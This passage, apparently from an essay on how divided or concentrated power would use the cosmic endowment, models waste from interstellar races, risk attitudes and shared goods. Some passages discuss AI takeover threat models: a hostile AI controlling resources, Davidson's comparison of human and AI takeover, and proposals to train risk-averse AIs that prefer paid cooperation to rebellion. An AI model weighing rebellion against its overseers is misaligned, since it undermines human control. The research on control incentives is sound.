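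Enforcing an agreement is harder than reaching one. Hanson argues that the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced forces can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, fast settlers are soon beyond the reach of threats or rewards. Sandberg likewise warns that major waste is possible if settlers lose contact before establishing good ground rules.

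There may be time to establish them. Over a billion light years, a probe that is faster by a billionth of the speed of light arrives about a year earlier. Settlers who expect their technology to improve can therefore gain by waiting, and Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might not launch until their technology is mature. A weaker group, however, would lose an open race, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

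Even when a treaty prevents waste, the ability to threaten it can change who gets what. This matters for an argument that Christiano (2019) examines in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an AI system with goals hostile to ours controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. We might hope humans would keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the reasoning: if the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI has. The argument requires a human group of similar size to have an analogous strategy for any the AI could use. Taylor developed the argument for "unit-sum" games, in which the players divide a fixed total. If a player can burn part of the total, the symmetry may fail.

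For example, a man and a woman who both have linear values could divide the endowment equally. He sees no value in what she would do with her half, while she values his projects 60% as much as her own. Either could start a war with a 70% chance of giving the attacker everything and a 30% chance of destroying everything.

Let full control be worth 100 to each of them. An equal division is worth 50 to him and a war he starts is worth 70, so his threat to attack is credible. For her, an equal division is worth 80, since she gets 50 from her own half and 30 from his. A war she starts is worth only 70, so she cannot credibly threaten one. He will accept 70% of the endowment in return for peace. She is willing to give it to him because 30% for her and 70% for him is worth 72 to her, and she can expect only 42 if he attacks.

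No war takes place and d is zero, but he has gained a fifth of the endowment. They have identical weapons, so she could copy anything he might do, but she can't make herself as indifferent to his projects as he is to hers. That difference is the only reason his threat is more credible than hers.

The ability to destroy resources can also protect their owner. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize settled territory, partly because a defender who can convert matter into energy could burn the territory's resources before an invader took them. This threat prevents conflict as long as the invader believes it and wants the resources.

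### The range of d

The evidence is strong that nobody needs to burn a large part of the endowment to travel fast. It is much weaker on whether rivals would burn a large part to improve their odds of winning each star. That depends on how far a probe can safely travel, how often probes fail and whether an early treaty would hold, all of which are unknown. A linear holder should therefore take seriously both a d close to zero and a d above one half. The uncertainty hardly matters to a satiable holder if waste is the only concern.

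The table uses the satiable holder from the earlier examples, who has ten billion stars before waste and a saturation level of one star.

| Source or argument | Implied d | Loss to a linear holder | Loss to a satiable holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, the wildfire model | None, because the fraction of resources that burns easily is unknown | Equal to d | Less than 1 part in a million unless d is above 99.99% |
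| Hanson, the later chapter | None, because the resources left for those who stay behind are unknown | Equal to d | As above |
| Eudaimonians who stop burning halfway out | At most 12.5% | At most 12.5% | About 1 part in 10^11 |
| Sandberg, the cost of speed | 10^-22 to 5 × 10^-9 | The same | Less than 1 part in 10^18 |
| Sandberg, using resources too early | None in the strict sense, because the holders do use the resources | All but 1 part in 10^30 | 1 part in 10^10 |
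| Two rivals, one round | 25% | 25% | 3 parts in 10^11 |
| Ten rivals, many rounds | 90% | 90% | 1 part in 10^9 |
| Hops of a million light years, everything burnt | 99.98% | 99.98% | Less than 1 part in a million |
| Christiano, influence as a fixed total | Zero by assumption | None | None |
| A threat that succeeds | Zero | None from waste, though the holder's share shrinks | None from waste |

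## When does each kind of holder prefer divided power to concentrated power?

If power is concentrated, a holder can rarely be sure that it will be the one in control. It therefore has to choose between a share of the endowment, which waste from rivalry will reduce, and a chance of getting the whole. The more the rivals would waste, the better that chance may seem. We assume for now that each holder cares only about the resources it controls, not about what others do with theirs, and that the rivalry cannot destroy everyone. The calculations below are illustrations unless attributed to a named source.

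### A sure share against a gamble

Under divided power, the holder is certain of a share s and keeps (1 − d)sR after waste. Under the gamble, it has a probability p of controlling all of R, with no waste, and otherwise gets nothing. Since V(0) = 0, a holder that maximises expected value prefers division when

V((1 − d)sR) > pV(R).

For a linear value, R cancels, which leaves

s(1 − d) > p.

The holder prefers divided power when the fraction of the endowment it would keep after waste exceeds its chance of winning everything. This is true when d < 1 − p/s, where d is the fraction wasted, p is the holder's chance of winning, and s is its share of the resources. A weak state with 5% of the resources and a 1% chance of winning a struggle for all of them would rather keep its share unless waste exceeds 80%. A strong state with 40% of the resources and a 70% chance of winning would rather gamble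 even if sharing wasted nothing.

For the saturating value x/(x + k), an endowment far larger than k is worth almost exactly 1, so the holder prefers division when its remaining share is worth more than p. Rearranging x/(x + k) > p gives

(1 − d)sR > k × p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of winning. A holder with an even chance of winning prefers division if it would have more than k left after waste. With a 99% chance, it would need more than 99k.

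Suppose that ten equal blocs of a billion people each could either divide 10^20 stars and waste 30% of them in competition, or give all the stars to one bloc chosen at random. Each bloc's share s and its chance of winning p are both 0.1, and the wasted fraction d is 0.3. To a linear bloc, division is worth 0.07 of full control and the gamble is worth 0.10, so it prefers the gamble. For a satiable bloc, let k be one star per person, or a billion stars in all. Division gives it seven billion stars per person, which puts it within about one part in seven billion of its maximum value. The gamble is worth only 0.1 of that maximum, so the satiable bloc prefers division.

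The table adds the two other curves from the earlier model. The gamble is worth 0.10 of full control to every bloc in it.

| Value function | Value of division, as a fraction of full control | Most waste the bloc accepts before it prefers the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | None |
| Square root | 0.26 | 90% |
| Logarithmic | 0.90 | All but about 1 part in a billion |
| Saturating | Just under 1 | All but about 1 part in 90 billion |

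The middle column also shows the smallest chance of winning for which each bloc would give up its share. Even the logarithmic bloc, whose value has no upper limit, would want at least a 90% chance.

The linear bloc's chance of winning equals its share, so it would be indifferent between sharing and gambling if sharing wasted nothing. Losing even a single star to waste would make it prefer the gamble. This comparison favours the gamble by ignoring the resources that a real struggle for total control would probably waste. If the struggle destroyed a fraction w of them, the linear bloc would prefer to share when s(1 − d) > p(1 − w). With p equal to s, it would choose whichever arrangement wasted less, so it would rather share and lose 30% than fight a war that destroyed 40%. A lottery wastes nothing, so ten linear blocs would all prefer one to the wasteful division, while ten satiable blocs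 would all prefer the division.

A bloc may also have both kinds of value. Suppose a fraction f of the value it would get from the whole endowment comes from a linear want and the rest from a satiable one. Division is then worth about (1 − f) + 0.07f, which is more than 0.1 unless f is above 97%. So a bloc can be mostly linear and still prefer to share. But when 10^20 stars are at stake, f can easily be above 97% even if the linear want is weak. The woman in the earlier example has only a weak linear wish for happy minds, but her f would be above 97%, so she would gamble in the bloc's position.

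### What people and states would choose

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which s equals p and sharing wastes nothing. They write that most people would much rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so somebody with a linear desire for power would be indifferent. Bostrom and colleagues infer that additional power loses value fairly rapidly for a typical person. They argue that, as long as nobody knows who will first build superintelligent AI, people therefore have reason to favour a scheme that works like insurance, spreading the gains and guaranteeing everyone some control over their own life.

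The example is good evidence that people value the first unit of power far more than the next nine, but weaker evidence that they value stars the same way. Someone might turn down power over nine strangers because she thinks it is wrong to rule them, and still want as many uninhabited galaxies as possible.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a similar example about land, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Quote of the week* (2014). He writes that a state will typically not risk losing all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, and a person will typically not stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it. He attributes this to diminishing returns and warns that AI systems need not have them.

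In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon uses a larger prize. She credits Posner with asking people whether they would rather have a happy life for certain or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most apparently choose the happy life. Salamon says she would not, but she suggests that people who would take the gamble at 10% consider it at one in 10^20, where they will probably find that they too are quite risk-averse.

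Salamon also shows that this preference depends heavily on where a value stops rising. She imagines a system whose only goal is to make up to n copies of some genome. If n is small, the system prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth has room for n copies. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the gamble is worth a hundred billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

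Salamon argues that an even higher limit may not make the system more willing to gamble for the universe. Suppose the limit is 10^200 copies, and the system sees a 10^-20 chance that unknown physics would give it enough resources to make them all. Those copies could outweigh everything it could do with the ordinary universe, so it would put all its resources into physics experiments. Twice as many galaxies would not double its chance of a discovery, so it might prefer a modest guaranteed share, much as a satiable holder would, even though its value is linear over everything in the known universe. The argument applies only to a holder that lets such tiny probabilities govern its choices.

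### If the winner is generous

The satiable bloc strongly prefers division only if the losers of a gamble would get nothing. Bostrom and colleagues' argument about minimal generosity also applies to the winner of a gamble. If one of the ten blocs won all 10^20 stars and gave 0.1% of them to the nine billion people in the other blocs, each person would receive about 11 million stars and, with k at one star, would be within a ten-millionth of full satisfaction.

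Let q be the probability that a rival who wins is at least this generous. The gamble is then worth about p + (1 − p)q to a satiable bloc, so compared with a nearly perfect outcome under division, it gives up

(1 − p)(1 − q).

This is the probability that the bloc loses and the winner gives it nothing. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, gambling reduces the bloc's expected value by 45%. If q is 0.99, the reduction is 0.9%. The formula omits the dissipation rate because the waste takes away almost none of the bloc's value. A satiable holder's preference therefore depends on its chance of getting nothing.

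The same gift hardly affects a linear bloc. A 90% chance of receiving a ninth of 0.1% of the endowment raises the value of the bloc's gamble from 0.1 to 0.1001.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, applies the point to people who might own shares in the companies that build advanced AI. He writes that someone with "a paltry 10 solar systems" could satisfy most personal wants as easily as someone with 1,000 galaxies, except for wants that depend on having more than others. People might not even need to invest, because he calculates that if one person with 1,000 galaxies gives away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive can have 10 solar systems. If the donated galaxy has 250 billion stars, each person would get about 30.

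On Bostrom's account, one generous owner among many is enough, which gives people who would hold no share a reason to prefer divided power. Suppose that each of ten holders has a 90% chance of being slightly generous. If one of them controls everything, everybody else has a 10% chance of getting nothing. If all ten keep a share and their characters are independent, the chance that none of them gives is one in ten billion. That chance would be much higher if the holders resembled one another, for instance because competition had eliminated every generous one. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the future would be slightly generous if many actors with different values each had some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor were generous.

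They also suggest why a powerful actor might give resources away. Someone who is unsure which moral claims are true can satisfy the undemanding ones with a tiny share of their resources, and many people want to be at least a little charitable. Bostrom is more guarded in the 2025 paper, noting that states, charities and philanthropists may behave differently after such a transformation, and that there may be other claimants to the cosmic endowment. He also doubts that the prospect of a gift will seem real enough beforehand to stop people from making desperate attempts to secure more. A person who would be satisfied with ten solar systems may still fight for a galaxy if she doesn't trust the donor.

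### Building holders that prefer the sure share

People's preferences are hard to change, but the designers of an AI system may be able to choose how it values resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing returns, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system had unintended goals, it would prefer a likely but modest payment for cooperating to a smaller chance of a successful rebellion.

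*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to train this disposition. The target was the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α at 0.01 per dollar. Adding 1 gives the equivalent function V = 1 − e^(−αx), which rises from 0 toward a limit of 1 and reaches half that limit at about $69. Under this function, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about as much as a certain $38.

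The rule for a sure share shows how little such a system would need. If winning brings practically unlimited resources, the system prefers a guaranteed payment y when 1 − e^(−αy) > p, or

y > −ln(1 − p)/α.

This comes to about $11 for a 10% chance of winning and $461 for a 99% chance. Even if the rebellion had only one chance in a million of failing, $1,382 would be enough. A linear, risk-neutral system with a 10% chance of seizing one year's world output would have to be offered about $8 trillion, using the 2017 figure that Bostrom and colleagues give. Dhoot and colleagues likewise regard outbidding rebellion as unaffordable when the system is risk-neutral.

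One of their test questions illustrates why the size of the prize stops mattering. The model starts with a hypothetical $70,000 in the bank and can take either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Failing either gamble loses the whole $70,000. The second option has by far the higher expected payoff, but under the target function both gains are worth almost the same, so the first option is better because its risk of ruin is 14% instead of 22%.

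Dhoot and colleagues trained four language models to imitate copies of themselves whose instructions described a risk-averse character. On the standard questions, the two models from Google's Gemma family came close to matching those copies, while the two from the Qwen family improved much less. On questions in unfamiliar formats, however, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. The experiment suggests that training can produce something like a satiable attitude to money. But the choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real chance of taking power.

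### Linear value without risk neutrality

So far, we have assumed that every holder maximises expected value, which makes a linear holder risk-neutral about resources. But a linear holder might reject that assumption. She might think that a universe with twice as many happy minds is exactly twice as good, and still refuse to trade a guaranteed universe for a 50% chance of two.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, summarised in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), allows this refusal to be rational. Expected utility theory considers how much a person values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Buchak adds the person's attitude to risk, represented by a function r that runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. To evaluate a gamble, one starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in value, multiplied by r of the probability of doing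 at least that well. Buchak calls the result risk-weighted expected utility. If r(p) = p, it is the same as ordinary expected utility.

In her example, a man can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up gives him a utility of at least 1 for certain, an 80% chance of at least 4, a 30% chance of at least 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

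so the standard theory narrowly favours it. If his attitude to risk is r(p) = p², the weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, and he takes the stable job. If r(p) is √p, the start-up is worth 4.88. He values the outcomes and judges their probabilities in the same way each time.

For a gamble between everything and nothing, the only improvement is from zero to V(R), which gets a weight of r(p). The linear holder's rule therefore becomes

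s(1 − d) > r(p).

With r(p) = p², the gamble in the ten-bloc example is worth 0.01 instead of 0.10. A linear bloc with this attitude prefers to share unless waste exceeds 90%. With r(p) = √p, the gamble is worth 0.32, so the bloc would take it even if sharing wasted nothing. The satiable bloc prefers division in all three cases, because its share is worth nearly 1.

The 90% threshold is the same as for a risk-neutral bloc whose value is the square root of resources, because √(s(1 − d)) > p and s(1 − d) > p² are the same condition. An observer who saw only choices between a sure share and an all-or-nothing gamble could not distinguish the two blocs.

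Choices about extra resources would reveal the difference. Suppose that each bloc already owns 100 galaxies for certain and must choose between another 0.4 of a galaxy and a coin toss for a whole one. The risk-neutral bloc's square-root curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the bloc values the toss at just under half a galaxy and takes it. The linear bloc with r(p) = p² values the toss at a quarter of a galaxy and takes the 0.4.

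The two blocs also differ in how much they lose to waste. If 30% of each bloc's share is certain to be wasted, the square-root bloc loses 16% of its share's value, while the linear bloc loses 30%, whatever its attitude to risk. A linear holder can therefore prefer divided power and still count every star wasted under it as a full loss.

Whether someone can have linear values and still refuse fair bets on resources depends partly on what "value" means. On Forethought's scale, which defines value by gambles, no one can. Buchak separates value from attitude to risk, which she represents with a function r. She proves that preferences satisfying certain axioms, weaker than those of the standard theory, determine a unique r and a utility scale that is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

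The kind of risk aversion that Forethought wants to give AI systems does not need Buchak's theory, because diminishing returns are compatible with maximising expected utility, as Forethought notes in a reply to readers of its newsletter. Buchak's theory is more controversial. Briggs (2015) explains in a review of Buchak's book, *Risk and Rationality*, that Buchak offers it as a rival account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people actually choose. One objection is that people who follow the theory can end up accepting a sure loss or forgoing a sure gain. Buchak replies that no argument, including this one, establishes that only expected utility maximisers are rational.

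Strong caution has drawbacks under either theory. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call an approach "timid" if it can pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, and argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. For example, the satiable holder with ten billion stars and a k of one star would refuse to exchange them for 10^20 stars if the exchange carried a one-in-a-billion risk of leaving her with nothing. Her refusal is reasonable if she only wants a comfortable life, since she has no use for the extra stars, but it is harder to defend as a moral view about how many happy people there should be.

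A linear holder with r(p) = p² would accept that exchange, because her attitude only doubles the weight of a very small risk. She becomes extremely cautious when the chance of winning is small. If ten billion people each had an equal share of 10^20 stars and an equal chance of winning them all, she would refuse the lottery unless competition would leave her with less than one of her ten billion stars.

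## When can a linear holder still do better under divided power?

If a linear holder places no value on resources held by others, and her chance of winning everything equals her share, she prefers gambling for everything to sharing as soon as sharing wastes anything. But a total utilitarian, for example, may also value a galaxy someone else owns if the owner fills part of it with happy people. She may therefore prefer divided power even if rivalry wastes much of the endowment. The calculations below are illustrations unless a source is named.

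### The value of other people's use

Let a be how much a holder values a unit of resources that others use, relative to a unit used exactly as she would wish. If a is 0.2, she values five of a neighbour's stars as much as one of her own. Since a may depend on how power is distributed, let a_D be its average under divided power and a_C its average when a rival controls everything.

The earlier comparison set a share s, reduced by waste, against a probability p of full control. With the value of others' use added to each side, she prefers division when

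(1 − d)[s + (1 − s)a_D] > p + (1 − p)a_C.

In the earlier example of ten blocs, s and p are both 0.1 and d is 0.3. If a bloc values a victorious rival's use of the stars a hundredth as much as its own, the gamble is worth 0.109. Division is worth 0.07 + 0.63a_D, which is more than 0.109 when a_D exceeds about 0.062. The next table gives this threshold for other cases.

| Value of a single rival's use (a_C) | 10% wasted | 30% wasted | 50% wasted |
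|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.062 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.190 | 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.762 | More than 1 |

Every entry is higher than the a_C in its row. If p equals s and a_D equals a_C, the bracket on the left of the condition equals the right-hand side. Division is then worth 1 − d times as much as the gamble, so it is worse whenever there is any waste. (The exception is a holder who thinks others' use is so harmful that the total is negative, since she would welcome the waste.) Caring about what others do is therefore not enough to make a linear holder favour division. She also needs a share larger than her chance of winning, or a reason to think that many owners will use resources better than one ruler would.

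For one person among billions, s and p are usually negligible, so the condition is roughly (1 − d)a_D > a_C. With 30% waste, other people's use has to be at least 43% better under divided power.

### An unlikely winner

Suppose a bloc has 10% of the resources and can either share power, which wastes 30% of all resources, or gamble on a 1% chance of winning everything. If it sees no value in anyone else's projects, it clearly prefers to share. If it values them at half of its own under either arrangement, sharing is worth 0.385 and the gamble 0.505, so it prefers the gamble. The bloc is indifferent when a, the value it places on others' projects relative to its own, is one sixth. Above that, it prefers the gamble because wasting 30% of all resources matters more to it than probably losing control of its own share.

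Trade can give holders with rare linear values a share far larger than their chance of winning. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a world with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of space as possible with flourishing minds. "Rivals" have linear goals that conflict with this, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" have diminishing values and care mainly about the Milky Way. When an auction allocates space, the easygoers bid up prices nearby, leaving the cheaper distant galaxies to the other two groups. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the bodhisattvas achieve about B/(B + R) of all the value they could want.

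In one of Forethought's examples, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A ruler picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being a bodhisattva. With N powerholders picked at random, the chance of including at least one person from either group is 1 − 0.9998^N, and the bodhisattvas' expected share is half of that, or about 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million. A bodhisattva would therefore prefer a million powerholders to one random ruler even if the million wasted 99.9% of the endowment.

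This result assumes that an easygoing ruler would leave the distant galaxies without value. If half of such rulers gave those galaxies to anyone who wanted them, and bodhisattvas and rivals received equal amounts, a random ruler would be worth about 25% to a bodhisattva. She would then accept at most 50% waste in exchange for divided power.

The shares of bodhisattvas and rivals are also very uncertain. Forethought multiplies rough guesses about how many people are strongly committed to doing good, reflect in the right way and start from the right intuitions, and gets a range from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas achieve little. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people will aim at the best future, Forethought guesses that altruists' share of those with roughly linear values will be about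 ten times their share of the population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, that is 1%, far below the half in the example. The figure is low because great wealth may bring out linear wants in people who are not altruistic at all.

Additional powerholders may also increase d. *The value of moral diversity* considers "destroyers", any one of whom could wreck the future, for instance by starting a very wasteful space race. More powerholders help up to about a million if there are no destroyers, but the best number is about 10,000 if there are. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could do such damage, and suspects that the best number overall is above the range its models suggest. The models assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen living people. Colleagues who seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a thousand of them might add little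 to what one would do.

### Would a single ruler use resources worse?

If everyone would eventually discover what is best and act on it, even a global dictator would produce a nearly ideal future. Then a_C and a_D would both be close to 1, so a linear holder would choose whichever arrangement wasted less. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts held this view.

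Forethought rejects it. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any goal. That agreement may disappear once technology can optimise for exactly what each person wants, because small differences in values could then lead to very different outcomes. For example, a life designed for the most pleasure might become a state of undifferentiated bliss, which somebody who values satisfied preferences would find close to worthless.

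Objective moral truths would not guarantee agreement either. Forethought argues that the truth might seem so alien that people would learn it and not care, or would avoid learning it in case it changed them. If there are no such truths, different people may reflect and reach different conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

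In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether utilitarians might split into camps that each want a slightly different kind of optimal pleasure, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2". Each camp might then value a universe full of the other's hedonium no more than one full of paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't think most people are in this position, and expects a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips.

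MacAskill's own estimate leaves the question open. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be, and that the essay's arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The 0.062 that the bloc needs in the main example falls within that range, but his estimate covers both divided and concentrated futures, so we can't use it to compare them.

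Disagreement by itself lowers a_C as much as a_D. Suppose 5% of people would use every star as a linear holder wishes, and everyone else would produce nothing of value. If resources are divided equally, 5% of those that survive go to good use. A ruler chosen by lottery has a 5% chance of putting everything to good use. Apart from waste, the expected value is the same, and the lottery only adds risk. If the other 95% of people each spent 2% of their resources well, a_D would rise to 0.069, and so would a_C, provided a ruler divided his budget the same way.

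Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that if groups with different values divide space, the future could achieve anything from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on how much space the groups with the best values control. A small increase in their share produces a small increase in value. Divided power may therefore make middling outcomes likely, but that does not make the average outcome better than under a random ruler.

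However, people rarely gain absolute power through a lottery. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether a human who used AI to take over the world would do more harm than an AI that took over by itself. One consideration is that a human who decides to take over is likely to be less moral than average. People's morality varies enormously, and Davidson suggests that selection for self-obsessed and ruthless people could be very strong.

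Because of this kind of selection, a linear holder can prefer divided power even if it wastes a lot. If 5% of ordinary owners would use their resources well, but only 1.25% of successful usurpers would, a linear holder with a negligible share prefers division unless division wastes more than 75% of the resources. But the owners under divided power may not be ordinary people, since a race for the stars might also favour the ruthless or, as in Hanson's model, those who care most about speed. The comparison therefore depends on how much worse usurpers are than the people who would do well in the competition.

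Rulers may also be bad at reflecting because it is too risky for anyone to contradict them. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that a dictator could end up surrounded by yes-men, while several powerholders with different ideologies could challenge one another. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. Holders with rare values might also develop the best case for them and persuade the others. This second benefit might continue up to about 10,000 powerholders. By that point, somebody would probably have had AI systems search every known value system anyway.

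On the other hand, secure power might improve a ruler. A ruler with no rivals to fear, honest advice from a superintelligent AI and centuries to think would have less reason to be cruel than past dictators had. But that depends on the ruler wanting the advice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

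### Paying for what everyone values

Dividing power can also change what people buy. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. Forethought's paper on these goods compares three ways of controlling $100 trillion. It uses the utility function given earlier, which has terms for basics, self-sims and a shared good that the paper calls "consensium".

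| Who controls the money | Basics | Self-sims | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners who do not coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An owner who acts alone buys none of the shared good, because she values self-sims five billion times as much. If all 10 billion owners agree to contribute equally, each dollar she contributes brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to her. That is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so she stops buying them. She also cuts her spending on basics from $400 to $100, where another dollar of basics is also worth 0.05. The deal would not be worth making with fewer than 5 billion participants.

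Under division, each owner gets about 260 units of value without coordination and 505 with it. A lottery for the whole $100 trillion is worth about 250. If rivalry wastes 30% of the money, uncoordinated division falls to 185 units, so everyone would prefer the lottery. Coordinated division falls to 355 and stays better than the lottery until waste reaches 51%. Although the owners in this model prefer self-sims to anything else their own money could buy, most of what they gain from division comes from the good they share.

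Larger gains from trade make more waste tolerable. In another of Forethought's examples, a million people each own a galaxy and value self-sims a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a thousand times as much value as before. They would prefer coordinated division to a lottery for all the galaxies unless division wasted more than 99.9% of the resources. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

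It is hard to get people to pay, because every owner would most like the others to fund the shared good while she keeps buying self-sims. Forethought examined contracts under which people pay only if at least 90% of the population signs. If 100 million people each valued the shared good 0.001% as much as self-sims, a successful contract would give everyone a benefit worth $900 for $1. In the model, the contract still has only a 0.001% chance of success, because each person's signature is so unlikely to be decisive. If they valued the shared good a hundred times more, the chance would be 99%. A contract that required everyone to sign would fail if a single person refused. People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the good so that they could avoid paying for it.

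For these reasons, Forethought favours broadly distributed power under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. It warns against millions of independent states with no way to compel contributions. But a government able to tax 10 billion owners could probably also stop them from wasting resources in a race. Coordination is therefore most likely where d is already low, and least likely in the fragmented worlds where a linear holder would most need a high a_D to make up for waste.

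A single ruler might also fund the shared good under an unusual decision theory, which treats a person's own choice as evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere in a very large universe will choose. If she spends a dollar on self-sims, others like her probably buy copies of themselves, which are worthless to her. If she spends it on consensium, they probably buy consensium too, and she values theirs as much as her own. Forethought thinks this reasoning could lead even a dictator to pay for consensus goods. That would raise a_C and remove much of the advantage of division, but only if the ruler accepted the theory and believed that enough distant decisions resembled hers.

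### When division lowers shared spending

Without coordination, dividing resources can reduce spending on a shared good. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and people value their private spending x with a square-root curve and total spending on the shared good g linearly, so that u = √x + 0.05g. A single ruler spends 100 units privately and gives the other 9,900 to the shared good. If 50 people have 200 units each and act alone, each still spends 100 privately, and the shared good gets 5,000. If they coordinate, each unit a person gives up privately brings 50 to the shared good, so each spends 0.04 privately and the shared good gets 9,998.

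Forethought proves that the same order holds for a class of curves with diminishing returns on both kinds of spending. Uncoordinated owners spend least on the shared good, a dictator spends more, and coordinated owners spend most. One person's private wants run out much sooner than those of many people, but coordination more than makes up for this.

A linear holder may not do better under divided power if private wants have a hard satiation threshold. Forethought considers the utility function u = min(1, x) + kg, where x is the number of units a person spends privately, g is the number spent on the shared good, and k is the value of each shared unit. One unit fully satisfies the private want, so a ruler with 1,000 units spends one on himself and 999 on the shared good. If 50 people divide the 1,000 units and k is 0.01, the shared good gets only 950. Even when they coordinate, each person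 who gives up a private unit gains only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 units of value from the shared good, so they all satisfy their private wants first. If k were 0.1, each would gain 5, and they would give all 1,000 units to the shared good.

Satisfying everyone first would use only a tiny part of the cosmic endowment. If 10 billion people each needed one star out of 10^20, they would use one part in 10^10. A linear holder who cared about the shared good would lose far more from 1% waste. Division has no offsetting benefit for her in this case, so she would do better under a ruler who shared her preferences.

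For people with the fixed-fraction budgets described earlier, a_D equals a_C, so a linear holder does better under a single ruler because competition under divided power wastes resources.

### Shared and unshared linear goals

A total utilitarian and a man who wants only paperclips both have linear values, but they have different reasons to want divided power. Nobody else makes paperclips for their own sake, so a_D and a_C are both zero for him. His condition for preferring divided power is still s(1 − d) > p, and with an average chance of winning, he always prefers the gamble to wasteful sharing.

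Coordination makes division even worse for the linear holder. In Forethought's model, each coordinated owner gives up $9,900 for the shared good. If a government took that much of his $10,000, he would have $100 left for paperclips. He would then prefer a lottery for everything even if division wasted nothing. Forethought acknowledges that democratic governments tax minorities for goods those minorities are indifferent to. Its paper *Convergence and Compromise* adds that majorities might also ban what a minority values most.

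The same tax benefits the total utilitarian if she values what it buys. She may also see some value in a selfish ruler's universe, since happy copies of the ruler are still happy minds. Suppose that she considers consensium ideal, values a dollar of self-sims a tenth as much, and ignores the small sums spent on basics. A selfish ruler's universe is then worth a tenth of the ideal to her. Coordinated division is better than this until waste reaches about 89%, but uncoordinated division is worse at any level of waste because its owners also buy self-sims.

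Her position is worse if her idea of happiness is very specific. If only hedonium-1 has much value to her and everyone else agrees to fund ordinary happy societies, the shared good might be worth 1% of her ideal to her. She would then be almost as isolated as the man who wants paperclips, even though she and her neighbours agree that happiness matters most.

People with different linear goals can sometimes compromise on a "hybrid good", such as a society that is both very blissful and very wise. Suppose two holders have equal shares and equal chances of winning, and each sees no value in the other's preferred use of resources. If a hybrid gives each of them 90% of the value they could get from the same resources, they prefer to share unless waste exceeds 44%. But a hybrid can at most double the value two linear holders get, and *Convergence and Compromise* considers even that unlikely when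 the best use of resources on each view is very particular. Similar values can make compromise harder. For example, two people who care about worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

People also won't necessarily agree to fund the most widely shared good. Forethought notes that a nationalist who values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as consensium would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. A total utilitarian would benefit from that deal only to the extent that the national project also produced happy lives.

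## What can competition cost a satiable holder besides a share?

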